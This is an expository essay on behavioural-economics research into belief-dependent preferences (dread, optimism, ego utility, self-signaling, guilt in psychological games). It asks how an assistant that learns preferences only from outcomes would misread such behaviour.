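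Schweizer and Szech (2017), in *Optimal Revelation of Life-Changing Information*, compare accepting news to taking a gamble over future feelings that leaves a person's belief unchanged on average. A person who dislikes such gambles refuses the news, just as a person averse to financial risk refuses a fair bet.

A person may refuse a test even when its result would be useful. Suppose, in Barigozzi and Levaggi's model, that the good state is worth 1, the bad state is worth 0, and the two are equally likely. The person picks a plan between 0 and 1 and loses the square of the distance between the plan and the truth. Without news, the best plan is 0.5, which loses 0.25 in either state, so the expected outcome is 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25. With full news, the plan always matches the truth and the average outcome is 0.5. Now suppose the person's feeling in the first period is the square root of the expected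 outcome. Without news, the feeling is √0.25 = 0.5. With news, it is 1 half the time and 0 the other half, which also averages 0.5. The person is therefore indifferent to news that would double their average outcome, and a slightly more anxious person would refuse it, but a state-based learner would recommend the test to both.

The economist Botond Kőszegi proved that anxiety of this sort keeps people from the doctor only in some cases. Suppose dread is 10b² and the news moves b up or down by x with equal chance. Average dread then rises by 10x², which is 2.5 for the decisive test and only 0.025 for news that moves the belief by five percentage points. News that is ten times smaller adds a hundredth as much dread, while the benefit of better treatment, under Kőszegi's assumptions, shrinks only in proportion. Anxiety should therefore keep people away when the news could be grave and almost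 never when it is minor. The usual reasoning is the reverse, since people with serious symptoms have more to gain from a visit. Anxiety should also not keep people away when every possible diagnosis is fully curable, or stop anyone from putting on sunscreen, which requires no news.

Some medical evidence is consistent with the idea that dread affects people's choices. Kőszegi (2003), in *Health anxiety and patient behavior*, cites studies in which 40 percent of high-risk patients declined a gene test for breast and ovarian cancer, and 57 percent declined to learn the result of a gene test for a type of colon cancer. The results were free and the patients' anonymity was guaranteed. In another study, women whose breast symptoms were getting worse waited longer to see a doctor than women whose symptoms were steady or fading. Kőszegi treats fear as a plausible but unproven explanation for these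 findings.

### Paying ten dollars not to know

A laboratory experiment can rule out more of the alternative explanations. In *Fantasy and Dread*, Ganguly and Tasoff (2016) offered young adults tests for two types of the herpes virus, of which people fear type 2 far more. The study covered 194 sexually active people aged 18 to 25, according to Claremont Graduate University (2014), where Tasoff worked. Participants had to pay $10 to avoid a test. Connecticut Public (2014) reported that the researchers drew blood even from those who refused, and had them pour it down the sink. The researchers also promised to keep the results confidential.

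Five percent paid to avoid the type 1 test, and three times as many paid to avoid the type 2 test. The most common reason they gave was that the result might cause them needless stress or anxiety.

To a learner that has only u(s), someone who pays $10 to avoid a test gets nothing for it, because testing doesn't change whether the person has the virus. The study's design makes an aversion to needles or a worry about privacy an unlikely explanation. The learner could treat the payment as a mistake, as Evans and colleagues' learner does when a walker makes a move that fits no preference. But mistakes should be about equally common for both viruses, and people avoided the test more often for the virus they feared more. If dread is k × b², with k larger for worse diseases, a decisive test at even odds raises expected dread by k/4, so the worse the disease, the more people should be willing to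 pay $10 not to know. Most participants still took both tests, so a learner would have to find out which people feel this way.

Ganguly and Tasoff also let people pay to learn the outcome of a lottery early. *Fantasy and Dread* reports that people were more likely to pay when the prize was larger, even though the knowledge was useless for any decision. The squared rule can explain both this and the herpes result. If hope for a prize grows with the square of its probability, settling an even chance raises average hope from 2.5 to 5. Dread would rise in the same way, so settling the chance is a gain when the feeling is pleasant and a loss when it is dread. A state-based learner would need to attribute two separate errors to people, one that makes them overpay for useless good news and one that makes them overpay to avoid useful bad news.

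*Croyances Individuelles* (Bénabou, 2017), a set of lecture slides on how people form beliefs, describes research finding that retirement investors in Sweden and the United States check the value of their portfolios online much more often on days when the market is up. Checking does not change what a portfolio is worth, so a learner that assumes rewards depend only on world states would have to explain the pattern by supposing that rising markets call for more decisions than falling ones.

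### Choosing what to expect

In the cases so far, the person updates their beliefs correctly and chooses only whether to get more evidence. If hope is pleasant, they might also be better off being more hopeful than the evidence warrants. In *Optimal Expectations*, Brunnermeier and Parker (2005) work out how much optimism would be best for the person.

The usual argument for accurate beliefs is that they lead to the best decisions. Brunnermeier and Parker answer that this shows accurate beliefs are best only if expecting something gives no pleasure of its own. They find it inconsistent to picture a person who plans for the future but enjoys only the present. In their model, a person holds some set of probabilities and acts on them. Well-being is the average, over the person's life, of how good things feel at each moment. With two periods and no discounting it comes to this:

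well-being = ½ × (payoff the person expects) + ½ × (payoff their actions really bring on average)

The best belief maximizes the sum of the pleasure it brings and the value of the decisions it leads to. A person has to use the same belief for both, so optimism increases the pleasure but makes the decisions worse.

A little optimism nearly always does more good than harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each percentage point of optimism adds 0.1 in pleasant anticipation, and that the damage to decisions is 0.005 times the square of the number of points. One point adds 0.1 and does 0.005 in damage. Ten points add 1 and do 0.5 in damage, which is the largest possible net gain. At twenty points, the benefit and the damage are both 2. The first point does so little damage because small departures from the best plan barely worsen its results. When mistakes do more harm, the best amount of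 optimism is smaller.

The model accounts for people who buy lottery tickets and insure their houses, because a small stake in a long shot lets them hope for a large win. It also predicts that people will disagree. In one of Brunnermeier and Parker's examples, a risky asset does well 75 percent of the time, but in equilibrium no investor believes that figure. Instead, 78 percent of investors put the chance at 82 percent and buy, while the other 22 percent put it at 38 percent and bet against the asset. Each group is too hopeful about its own bet.

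A learner like the one Evans and colleagues built would infer that the ticket buyer wants money and has a false belief about the odds. It would keep the desire for money and discard the belief, so the assistant would stop buying tickets. The person would save the price of the ticket but lose a week of hoping, which may have been what they were paying for.

A good objection to the theory is that people who could believe anything would believe things that nobody believes. *A Behavioral Defense of Rational Expectations* considers someone whose progress towards a target depends on both effort and random luck. If free to believe anything, this person would believe that luck will take them exactly to the target, and make no effort. Bushong suggests an even better delusion, that everyone who saves sensibly will have a wonderful afterlife, which would make people happy and also get them to save sensibly.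 Brunnermeier and Parker rule out such beliefs by assumption. In their model, people know what each action would yield in each state, and can misjudge only the odds of things that could really happen. They accept that further limits may be needed.

It is also unclear who chooses the belief. Picking the best illusion requires the true odds, and a person who knew the true odds could not hold the illusion. Brunnermeier and Parker reply with what they call a speculative account of the brain, in which the process is hard-wired and subconscious. People may start out hopeful and think harder when the stakes are high, which brings their beliefs closer to the truth. Bénabou and Jean Tirole offer a more believable mechanism, in which people cannot choose a belief but can influence what they notice and remember. Charles Darwin found that he forgot facts that went against his results more easily than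 welcome ones, so he made it a rule to write them down at once.

Bénabou describes an experiment in which Guy Mayraz tested whether hope alone can change people's forecasts. Mayraz gave 145 people charts of past wheat prices and a bonus for predicting a later price accurately. A random draw made each of them a farmer, who earned more if the price was high, or a baker, who earned more if it was low. They all had the same charts and could not affect the price. Farmers nevertheless predicted higher prices than bakers did, consistent with wishful thinking. Bénabou concludes that neither rational forecasting nor a fixed bias can explain this difference, and that pride can't either, since the price of wheat did not reflect on anyone's abilities.

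A state-based learner would have to conclude that the draw had made some people worse at reading charts. It could model the bias and correct it, which is what anyone would want when forecasting wheat prices. But Mayraz's result supports counting beliefs less strongly than Ganguly and Tasoff's does, because a wish can distort a person's forecast without the person wanting it to, whereas the people who avoided the herpes tests paid not to learn their results.

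### Living as if the gene were absent

The best field evidence comes from people at risk of Huntington's disease, who are in almost the same position as the person in the example. Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey, in *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing*, used a study of 1,001 people in the United States and Canada who had a close relative with the disease and had not taken the gene test when they joined. Roughly every nine months, over about ten years, participants answered questions about their lives and rated their chance of carrying the gene from 0 to 100. At each visit, an investigator also examined them for early signs and recorded how likely they seemed to have the disease, but did not tell them this assessment.

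Fewer than 10 percent took the test during the study. Among untested people whose signs made the investigator at least 99 percent sure they had the disease, the average estimate of their own chance was 52 percent, and 11 percent of them said they had no chance of having it. Oster and colleagues later corrected their calculation of how the actual risk rises with symptoms, but the correction does not affect these reported beliefs.

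People also acted on what they said. After adjusting for age and similar factors, those who knew they carried the gene were more than twice as likely to have retired as those who knew they did not. People who were unsure retired at the same rate as those who knew they did not carry it, even when their symptoms made the disease at least 90 percent likely. One would expect their rate to fall between those of the other two groups.

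Oster and colleagues explain this with a version of optimal expectations. An untested person can choose a hopeful belief and enjoy it, but has to act on it, and is worse off later if they turn out to be ill and have planned badly. People cannot unlearn a test result, so taking the test means giving up the hopeful belief for good. As the true risk rises, living as if healthy becomes a more harmful mistake, so the model predicts that more people will take the test, and more do. Many take it only to confirm what their symptoms have already shown, and Oster and colleagues estimate that up to half of people at risk will eventually do this.

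The standard model, in which beliefs only guide choices, can explain low testing if the test has a large enough hidden drawback. Oster and colleagues argue that it cannot explain why people's beliefs are so hopeful, or why anyone would accept that drawback to confirm what they already know.

The disease itself could also explain the hopeful beliefs. *Impaired awareness in Huntington disease* (2013) notes that damage to particular brain regions can leave patients unable to recognise their own symptoms, which is different from denial. This is a serious objection to the 52 percent figure, because the people with the clearest signs are also the most likely to have the damage. But it does much less to explain why people with no symptoms refuse the test, and they refuse it most often.

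No single curve relating dread to the chance of illness fits every group of patients. Schweizer and Szech dispute a claim by Kfir Eliaz and Ran Spiegler that models of anticipatory utility cannot explain why patients who expect to be healthy are keener on information than patients who expect to be ill. They reply that the models can explain this if patients may choose tests that give good news clearly but leave bad news vague. In the Huntington's data the pattern is reversed, with testing more common at higher risk. A learner that counts dread would therefore need to estimate the curve separately for different people and diseases, and a wrong estimate could lead it to conclude that someone who wants to know their result would rather not.

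A learner with only u(s) can explain the behaviour of the people in the study in two ways. It can conclude that they care little about planning for an illness that will disable them, in which case the assistant stops raising the subject. Or it can correctly infer that they underestimate their risk and treat this as an error, like the walker's belief about the noodle shop, in which case the assistant tells them what the investigator saw. In Oster and colleagues' model, however, these people are not making a mistake by staying untested, and they have been giving up good plans to keep the hopeful belief that the assistant would correct.

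## The case for counting what people believe about themselves

Most people like to think they are able, kind or honest. Economists call the value people place on such beliefs ego utility. The state-based view treats pride in such beliefs as a side effect, but people sometimes pass up a chance to do good in order to keep a good opinion of themselves.

*Identity as Self-Image* (Bénabou and Henkel, 2025) describes an experiment in which German university students could send €15 to a charity for children with cancer by clicking anonymously on the words "I support the destruction of the environment." Clicking on a statement in favour of protecting the environment sent nothing. The students understood that the click had no other effect, but 40 percent still refused to make it. A learner that used only a reward over world states, u(s), would conclude that those students cared little about the children.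 It seems more likely that they did not want to be the kind of person who says such a thing. Some may have disliked stating a falsehood, though, and a state-based reward could include that.

Molnar and Loewenstein suggest that people evolved to care about these beliefs because attractive and well-regarded people were more likely to survive and have children. Someone who enjoys believing that they are attractive has a reason to make it true.

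### Good enough to try

Kőszegi (2006), in *Ego Utility, Overconfidence, and Task Choice*, models a choice like the one between a salaried job in a record shop and a shop of one's own. The person first gathers as much free information about their ability as they like. Then, in each of two rounds, they choose the job, which pays 0, or the shop, which pays 1 if it succeeds and −1 if it fails. Their utility in each round is:

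utility = money + w × (1 if they believe they are good enough for the shop, otherwise 0)

Being good enough means that the shop would make money on average, and w is how much the belief matters to them.

The person follows Bayes' rule but decides when to stop gathering information. Someone who thinks they are good enough may stop to protect that opinion, while someone who thinks they are not has no good opinion to lose and keeps looking. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 of 100 people are good enough, and that the first piece of feedback is right 80 percent of the time. Fifty people get good news, which is true for 40 of them, and all 50 stop. The other 50 continue until they know the truth, and 10 of them turn out to be good enough. In the end 60 people think they are good enough, but only 50 are. The average probability people assign to being good enough is still 50 percent, because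 the 50 who stopped early are only 80 percent sure.

People can be overconfident in this way without reasoning badly. Bénabou likewise warns against concluding much from surveys in which three-quarters of people rate themselves above average, since Bayesians who have seen different evidence can honestly give such answers.

Confident people don't always act on their confidence. Suppose someone can learn their ability only by running a shop, and they put their chance of success at 55 percent. If success earns 1 and failure loses 1, the shop earns 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.1 on average in a single round. But if failure would convince them that they aren't good enough, opening the shop also lowers their expected ego utility by 0.45w, where w is the weight they place on ego utility. If w is above about 0.22, they keep their job and go on believing that they could have run a shop. As w grows in Kőszegi's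 model, people become more overconfident on average, while the share who try the ambitious task falls towards zero.

Someone whose shop does badly may keep it open too long, because only another year of trading could restore their opinion of themselves. Kőszegi uses the same reasoning to explain why employees who rate themselves above their colleagues dislike performance pay. This reasoning may also explain why too few small investors buy shares, while those who buy them trade too much. Picking any shares tests an investor's skill, but someone who already follows the market learns roughly the same amount about their skill whether they trade a lot or a little.

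If a person refuses to open a shop in one case and refuses to close one in another, a learner with only u(s) might infer that they hate risk in the first case and love it in the second. A single value of w can explain both refusals. Raising the stakes helps tell these explanations apart. If all the gains and losses were ten times as large, someone who cared only about average earnings would make the same choice as before. The person protecting their self-image would be more willing to open the shop, because it would now earn 1 on average and w would have to exceed 2.2 to keep them away.

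Kőszegi proves that people with ego utility prefer to receive a given amount of information in small pieces, because they can then stop at a good moment. A novelist might accept an assistant's comments one chapter at a time but refuse a verdict on the whole book.

### What a gift tells the giver

People also learn about themselves from what they do. A dieter who goes to bed hungry may even enjoy the hunger as proof of willpower. Bodner and Prelec use the term self-signaling for acting in order to get such evidence. In their model, as Molnar and Loewenstein explain, a person gets utility from an act's outcomes and also diagnostic utility from what the act reveals about them.

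In Bénabou and Tirole's 2011 model, people can learn about themselves from their own actions because they later forget their motives. When a person decides whether to give, they know how much they care about the recipient. Later they remember the gift but can't reliably recall their motive, so they judge their character by the act, much as a stranger would. Because they foresee this, they choose the act partly for the evidence it will leave about their character. A person who remembered their motives perfectly would learn nothing from the gift and would have no reason to signal to themselves.

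Suppose that half of people are generous and always give. A gift costs 2. Being certain that one is generous is worth 3, and a weaker belief is worth proportionally less. Only selfish people ever keep the money, so keeping it reveals selfishness and brings no ego utility. A selfish person therefore gains from giving if

3 × P(generous | gave) > 2

If no selfish person gave, a gift would prove generosity and a selfish giver would gain 3 − 2 = 1, so some selfish people would start giving. If they all gave, a gift would leave the belief at one half and a selfish giver would get 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, so some would stop. Selfish people are indifferent when a gift implies a two-thirds chance of generosity. In a group of 50 generous and 50 selfish people, this happens when half of the selfish people give, because 50 of the 75 givers are then generous.

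A learner with only u(s) sees 75 people each give up 2 and infers that they all value the recipient's gain at 2 or more. But the 25 selfish givers value it at 0. If the generous givers value it at exactly 2, the average among all givers is 1.33, so the learner has overestimated it by half. The gift is some evidence of caring, since it raises the chance that the person is generous from one half to two thirds. But an assistant that treated it as proof of caring might set up an automatic monthly donation. A selfish giver would then lose the money without getting the evidence of generosity they were paying for, because they would not have chosen to make each gift themselves.

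The selfish givers' spending does not raise total self-esteem either. If only generous people gave, 50 people would be certain of their generosity, for a total value of 150. With the imitators, 75 people each hold a belief worth 2, which also totals 150. The recipients are better off, but an assistant cannot raise average self-image by helping people to signal. Bénabou and Tirole show that people can even get trapped into investing more and more in an identity, such as their work or a political cause, and end up less happy.

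Some field evidence fits self-signaling well. Bénabou and Henkel describe a Chinese mobile-phone company that offered cinema tickets by text message. A discount raised sales, and so did a promise to give money to charity for each ticket. When the company combined a discount with a moderate donation, sales rose and then fell as the discount grew. In a follow-up survey, people were less likely to give feeling good about themselves as a reason for buying when the discount was larger. If people cared only about the film, the money and the charity, a lower price could not have put them off. But a lower price also makes buying a ticket weaker evidence of the buyer's generosity.

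In another experiment, participants divided money with another person sixteen times. They gave less after a generous round and more after a selfish one, as though they were keeping track of how generous they had been. A learner that assigned the recipient a fixed value would have trouble with this pattern. Honesty seems to matter to people in a similar way. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi had participants roll a die in private and paid them more for reporting higher numbers, except that a six earned nothing. They estimated that 39 percent told the truth and only 22 percent lied to get the most money, although nobody could have caught a participant lying.

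Direct tests of the mechanism have been less successful. Van der Weele and von Siemens gave people a bracelet after they had decided how much to donate. Some would earn a bonus only if they brought the bracelet back intact two weeks later, so it was likely to remind them of their decision. If people give partly to impress their future selves, those who expected a reminder should have given more, but they did not give significantly more. Grossman reasoned that people would signal more if they knew their choice would take effect only one time in three, because generosity would then cost less on average. People who knew this were slightly more generous, but again the difference was not significant. The evidence that people care about their self-image is therefore stronger than the evidence for this account of how they maintain it.

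### News about looks and intelligence

In an experiment by Eil and Rao, participants took an intelligence test or went speed-dating, where others rated their looks. They then estimated their rank in a group of ten and earned more for accurate estimates. Three times they learned whether they ranked above or below another member of the group, and they revised their estimate each time. They followed Bayes' rule fairly closely after good news but gave bad news too little weight. This difference disappeared when the ranking was based on meaningless cards.

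At the end, people who thought they ranked near the top were willing to pay to learn their true rank, while those who thought they ranked near the bottom would look only if paid. This is good evidence that the belief itself mattered, since the rank had no further use in the experiment. But it conflicts with the details of Kőszegi's model, in which people with a low opinion of themselves have nothing to lose and want to know more. Kőszegi cites psychological studies that found more interest in information after made-up bad feedback. A learner therefore cannot assume that the people who avoid the truth are always the confident ones or always the insecure ones.

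Möbius and colleagues asked participants how likely they were to have scored in the top half on an intelligence test. They then gave each person four signals, each with a 75 percent chance of being right. Someone who starts at 50 percent should move to 75 after a favourable signal and to 25 after an unfavourable one. According to Bénabou, people moved too little in both directions, and significantly less after bad news. When the signals were about a robot's score, the asymmetry disappeared. Because chance determined which signals were wrong, the researchers could also show that inflated confidence made people more willing to enter a tournament instead of taking a fixed rate for their work.

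Replications have been mixed. *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs* (Qiao, 2026) cites experiments that found no asymmetry or a stronger response to bad news. Drobner found one likely reason, which is that people were too optimistic when they did not expect to learn the truth soon, but not when they expected to learn it immediately. Coutts, who found no bias towards good news, had told participants that they would get the answer at the end. If people distort beliefs to enjoy them, they gain little by doing so for a few minutes. Buser and colleagues gave the same people three tests and found that bias on one did not predict bias on another, so a learner could not measure a person's bias once and apply the result everywhere.

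The distortion may also come later, through memory. Zimmermann found that people responded sensibly to news about their intelligence immediately after getting it. A month later, good news still affected their beliefs, but bad news barely did. Raising the reward for accuracy tenfold restored much of the effect of bad news and made no difference to good news. Outside the laboratory, Huffman and colleagues asked about 230 store managers to recall their rank in a recent company tournament and paid them for accuracy. Bénabou and Henkel report that 56 percent remembered a better rank than they had achieved, and 24 percent a worse one.

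Like the wheat forecasts, these flattering memories are weaker evidence than giving up money to avoid learning one's rank, because the managers might be glad to have an assistant correct them.

### Choosing not to know whom a choice hurts

Dana and colleagues studied the same kind of choice in a test of kindness. Participants chose between options A and B, which paid different amounts to them and a stranger. They always earned a dollar more from A, but the stranger's payment depended on which of two equally likely situations they were in.

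| Situation | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Interests conflict | $6 for the chooser, $1 for the stranger | $5 for each |
| Interests agree | $6 for the chooser, $5 for the stranger | $5 for the chooser, $1 for the stranger |

When participants knew that option A would pay them $1 more than option B but leave a stranger with $4 less, 74 percent chose B. In another version, they didn't know whether their interests conflicted with the stranger's, but could find out for free by clicking a button. Only 56 percent clicked, and 87 percent of those who didn't chose A. Someone who valued the stranger's $4 above their own $1 would always have looked. Not looking let people take the extra dollar without seeing themselves as selfish.

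Only 32 people in the original experiment could choose whether to look, but the result has held up. A review by Vu and colleagues, covering 6,531 participants in 22 studies, found that 40 percent avoided the information. The self-image explanation has less support. Exley and Kessler repeated the experiment with a third person receiving the chooser's share, so that no choice could be selfish. Fewer people avoided the information, but many still did. Exley and Kessler estimated that self-image accounted for only 19 to 34 percent of the avoidance, which leaves a large role for inattention and confusion.

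For many people the protection also seems to be worth very little. Serra-Garcia and Szech gave participants an envelope that held either a $10 donation or nothing. Participants could open it before choosing between donating its contents and taking about $2.50 for themselves. When opening it was free, slightly fewer than half left it closed. About 30 percent left it closed even when doing so cost them ten cents, and about 70 percent left it closed when opening it cost ten cents. So a twenty-cent difference changed what roughly 40 percent of people did.

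A state-based learner that saw only the informed version of Dana's experiment would conclude that most people care about the stranger, and its assistant would click the button for them. Some of them would then feel obliged to give up a dollar they had arranged to keep. An assistant that counted self-image might not click it, but the stranger would lose $4 whenever the two people's interests conflicted. The experiment shows that people value a clear conscience, but the stranger's loss is a reason to hesitate before helping them keep one.

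### Confidence as a means

People might protect their self-image only because it is useful. In a model that Bénabou and Tirole published in 2002, a person plans to do something difficult but will be tempted to give up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that success is worth 10 points to the person and the effort takes away 4. When planning, they want to make the effort if the chance of success is above 40 percent. When the time comes, weak willpower makes the effort feel like a loss of 6 points, so they go ahead only if they think the chance is above 60 percent.

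If the true chance is 50 percent, someone who believes it is 65 percent makes the effort and gains 5 − 4 = 1 on average, while someone with an accurate belief gives up. If the true chance is 30 percent, the same belief leads them to lose 1 on average. If the true chance is above 60 percent, they would make the effort even with an accurate belief. On this account, a flattering belief is worth having only when it leads a person to do something worthwhile that they would otherwise give up on.

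Bénabou and Henkel describe evidence that people use confidence to motivate themselves. Chen and Schildberg-Hörisch found that overconfident people worked harder at a computer task, and that their effort fell when they received accurate feedback. Bönisch and colleagues surveyed students repeatedly and found that the students' estimates of how much studying would improve their results rose by about 20 percent as exams approached, then dropped sharply afterwards. This drop suggests that the optimism served to motivate studying rather than being valued for its own sake.

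Confidence can also help a person impress others. Schwardmann and van der Weele told some participants that they would have to convince an interviewer that they had done well on an intelligence test. According to Bénabou, these participants were about 50 percent more confident than the others before receiving any feedback. Higher confidence led to better evaluations, except from interviewers trained to detect lies.

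These results suggest that people do not want every flattering belief for its own sake. But the students who refused to click on the statement about the environment had no task to persevere with and nobody to impress. Bénabou and Henkel observe that people about to die still care a great deal about their self-image and dignity. Kőszegi adds that confidence does not always motivate people. Where less able people must work harder to succeed, the 2002 reasoning implies that people should underrate themselves, because a low opinion would make them try harder. This may apply to driving, since drivers who doubt their skill have reason to take more care. Yet Kőszegi cites a survey in which 90 percent of drivers considered themselves better than the median driver. Such surveys are weak evidence, for the reason Bénabou gives, but they point towards ego utility.

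Bénabou treats both motives within one framework, and notes that they predict similar behaviour but may have different implications for welfare. Consider a student who overrates their ability in mathematics, asks an assistant for an honest assessment of their practice papers, and lets the assistant decide when to give it. If the student has a fair chance of passing but is close to giving up, both motives are reasons to wait until after the exam. If the student is so confident that they have stopped revising, their confidence is no longer useful as a means to passing, and the assistant should give its assessment before the exam. An assistant that also valued the student's confidence for its own sake would have to weigh the better exam result against the loss of pride.

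The advice differs most once the exam is over and the student has given up mathematics for good. If confidence was only a means to effort, the assistant can now give its assessment without harming the student. If the student values being good at mathematics as part of who they are, the assessment still hurts, and no later decision will make up for the hurt. Even before the exam, an assistant that treated confidence as a means could replace it with a study partner or a series of deadlines and then tell the truth. Neither would replace the belief for a student who simply likes to think of themselves as good at mathematics.

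## The case for counting what people think others believe

A traveller takes a taxi in a country whose tipping customs they don't know. They would feel bad about tipping less than the driver expects, so they try to guess what the driver expects and tip that amount. The traveller is acting on a second-order belief, which is a belief about what another person believes.

Battigalli and Dufwenberg (2020), in *Belief-Dependent Motivations and Psychological Game Theory*, a survey published in its final form in 2022, write the traveller's utility like this:

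utility = money left − θ × max(0, tip the driver expected − tip the driver got)

Here θ is how strongly the traveller feels guilt about letting the driver down. If θ is above 1, the guilt from each dollar held back from the expected tip outweighs the benefit of keeping it, so the traveller pays what they think the driver expects and no more. If the reward depended only on how much money each person ends up with, the best tip would be the same whatever the driver expected. Economists have made similar arguments about gratitude, surprise and reputation. If they are right, a learner that uses only what people did and what they received cannot represent some of the most common social motives.

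### Payoffs that depend on beliefs about beliefs

An ordinary game specifies the players, their possible actions and each player's payoff for each outcome. Geanakoplos, Pearce and Stacchetti (1989), in *Psychological Games and Sequential Rationality*, let payoffs depend on beliefs as well. A player has beliefs about what the others will do, beliefs about the others' beliefs, and so on without end. Together these beliefs form a belief hierarchy, and a game whose payoffs depend on it is called a psychological game.

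One of their examples is the bravery game, which Bjorndahl, Halpern and Pass (2016), in *Bayesian Games with Intentions*, restate. A person must act boldly or timidly in front of a friend, who has nothing to decide. The person would rather be timid, unless they think the friend expects boldness. If q is the probability of boldness that they think the friend has in mind, the payoffs are:

bold: 2 − q

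timid: 3 × (1 − q)

When q is 0, being timid gives a reward of 3 and being bold gives 2. When q is 1, being timid gives 0 and being bold gives 1.

In a Nash equilibrium of an ordinary game, no player could do better by changing only their own action. A psychological equilibrium also requires everyone's beliefs, at every level of the hierarchy, to match what the players do. The bravery game has one equilibrium in which the person is timid, as everybody expects, and another in which the person is bold, as everybody expects. In both, the person strictly prefers the action they take.

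This is the simplest proof that rewards over actions are too narrow. Since the friend does nothing, such a reward consists of only two numbers, one for bold and one for timid. Either number can be higher, but the two can't make boldness strictly better in one equilibrium and timidity strictly better in the other.

*Language-based Games* (Bjorndahl, Halpern and Pass, 2013) describes a game in which Bob wants to propose to Alice if she isn't expecting it and to wait if she is. The game has no equilibrium, because an equilibrium requires Alice's beliefs to be accurate and Bob wants them to be wrong. People do manage to surprise each other, so an assistant that assumed everyone's beliefs were in equilibrium would be no help to Bob.

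A model of conformity by the economist Douglas Bernheim, which Battigalli and Dufwenberg's survey simplifies, illustrates how reputation can affect behavior. People's taste in clothes runs from 0 (dull) to 2 (bright), and everyone admires a taste of 1. A person loses the square of the gap between what they wear and what they like, plus the square of the gap between 1 and the taste that onlookers attribute to them. Suppose everyone wears 1, and onlookers assume that anyone who doesn't has a taste of 0 or 2. Someone whose taste is 0.5 loses 0.25 by conforming and 1 by dressing as they like, so they conform.

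Now suppose onlookers will learn everyone's real taste afterwards. Clothes can no longer affect anybody's reputation, so people wear what they like. Their tastes and wardrobes are the same as before, and the only change is what onlookers learn after the choice. In ordinary game theory, information that arrives after the last move never affects the predicted behavior.

Defenders of state-based rewards can reply that people want a good reputation for what it brings them later, such as customers or friends. Battigalli and Dufwenberg accept that economists sometimes use a payoff for reputation as shorthand for repeated dealings among people who don't value beliefs in themselves. This reply explains why a shopkeeper cares about reputation, but it explains less well why a traveller cares about the opinion of the driver, whom he will never meet again.

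### Gratitude and games played over time

Geanakoplos and colleagues let a player's payoffs depend on beliefs, but only on the player's own beliefs before play begins. *Dynamic psychological games* (Battigalli and Dufwenberg, 2009) removes both limits, so payoffs can also depend on beliefs that players revise during the game, on other players' beliefs, and on what players had planned to do. It also drops the requirement that players be in equilibrium, since people facing a new situation often have no reason to expect the same thing as each other.

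Gratitude and resentment need these additions because they respond to intentions. In one example, Cleo suddenly pushes Dan over, and Dan considers emptying a bucket of water over Cleo. If Cleo was only trying to hug Dan, Dan would rather forgive.

The survey gives a version with numbers. The first player can leave the second with $5, or can let the second choose between taking $9 and leaving $1 for the first, or giving the first $9 and keeping $1. A player's kindness is the amount they think the other will get, minus the midpoint between the most and the least they could have given. A first player who hands over the choice expecting the second to take the $9 has a kindness of 9 − 7 = 2. One who does it expecting to be given the $9 has a kindness of 1 − 3 = −2. For the second player, giving has a kindness of 4 and taking has a kindness of −4. The second player's utility is:

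utility = money + θ × own kindness × the other's kindness

When θ = 1, giving to the generous first player is worth 1 + 8 = 9 and taking is worth 9 − 8 = 1. With the grasping first player, giving is worth 1 − 8 = −7 and taking is worth 9 + 8 = 17. The second player's best reply changes from giving to taking, even though the first player's action and the money at stake are the same in both cases.

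### Guilt in a trust game

Guilt aversion is a reluctance to give others less than one thinks they expected. Economists mostly study it with trust games. In the survey's version, the first player can end the game, leaving both players with $5, or trust the second player. The second player can then share, which gives each of them $10, or keep everything, which gives the second player $14 and the first nothing. The second player's utility has the same form as the traveller's:

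utility = own money − θ × max(0, what the other expected − what the other received)

Let q be the probability that the trusting first player assigns to the second player sharing, so the first player expects 10q dollars. The second player can't observe q and must use their best estimate. If θ is 0.5, keeping the money is worth 14 − 5q to the second player and sharing is worth 10.

| Probability of sharing the other is thought to expect | Guilt from keeping | Utility of keeping | Utility of sharing | Choice |
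|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5 | 9 | 10 | Share |
| 90% | 4.5 | 9.5 | 10 | Share |
| 80% | 4 | 10 | 10 | Indifferent |
| 50% | 2.5 | 11.5 | 10 | Keep |

The second player shares the money only if they believe the first player thought sharing was more than 80 percent likely. If they believe the first player thought it was 50 percent likely rather than 90 percent, they keep the money and feel less guilty than they would have felt keeping it in the 90 percent case. They care about money and about letting people down equally in both cases.

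Suppose someone gives up $4 so that a stranger can have $10, and later refuses to do it again. A learner that records only the payments would have to infer that the person had become less generous or had made a mistake. Looking for signs of guilt would not help much either because, as Battigalli and Dufwenberg point out, a person who shares to avoid guilt never feels any, even though guilt explains why they shared.

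Trusting also changes what the second player believes. A first player who ends the game gets $5, so trusting makes sense only if 10q is at least 5. A second player who is trusted can therefore infer that q is at least 50 percent, and that keeping the money will cause them at least 5θ of guilt. If θ is above 0.8, the guilt outweighs the $4 they would gain, so they share. A first player who can follow this reasoning will trust the second player. Battigalli and Dufwenberg call this argument psychological forward induction. It depends on what the second player believes after seeing the first player's move, which the 1989 framework left out.

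Gratitude leads to the opposite prediction in this game. The less a first player expected to get back, the kinder it was to trust, so a grateful second player shares more when expectations are low. Engler, Kerschbamer and Page (2018) note in *Guilt averse or reciprocal?* that models of guilt predict that sharing rises with the second-order belief, that models of reciprocity predict that it falls, and that earlier experiments had not settled the matter. If a group contains both guilt-averse and reciprocal people, their responses could cancel out and make it look as though nobody cares what others expect.

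### Promises and the experiments on guilt

Gary Charness and Martin Dufwenberg ran the best-known test in 2006, and Battigalli's lecture slides *Trust and Guilt Aversion* (2025) describe the design. The payoffs were those of the game above, except that a second player who cooperated rolled a die to decide the first player's payment. The first player had a five in six chance of getting $12 and otherwise got nothing, for an average of $10. First players saw only their own payment, so one who got nothing couldn't tell bad luck from betrayal, and the second player's reputation was fairly safe whether or not they cooperated.

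Some pairs could send messages before playing, and promises made cooperation more common. Guilt aversion could explain this. If the first player believes the second's promise to cooperate, the first expects more, and the second, knowing this, would feel guiltier about breaking it. Second players who thought more was expected of them also cooperated more often, and Charness and Dufwenberg took this correlation as evidence of guilt aversion. Christoph Vanberg challenged their interpretation in 2008, arguing that people keep promises because they have given their word, whatever the other person expects.

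The false consensus effect, people's tendency to assume that others think as they do, could also cause the correlation. In a group of 100 second players who feel no guilt, 50 might like to share and assume that most people do, so they guess that first players expect sharing 70 percent of the time. The other 50 might like to keep the money, assume that most people would, and guess 30 percent. The people with high second-order beliefs would then be exactly the people who share, even though their beliefs don't influence what they do.

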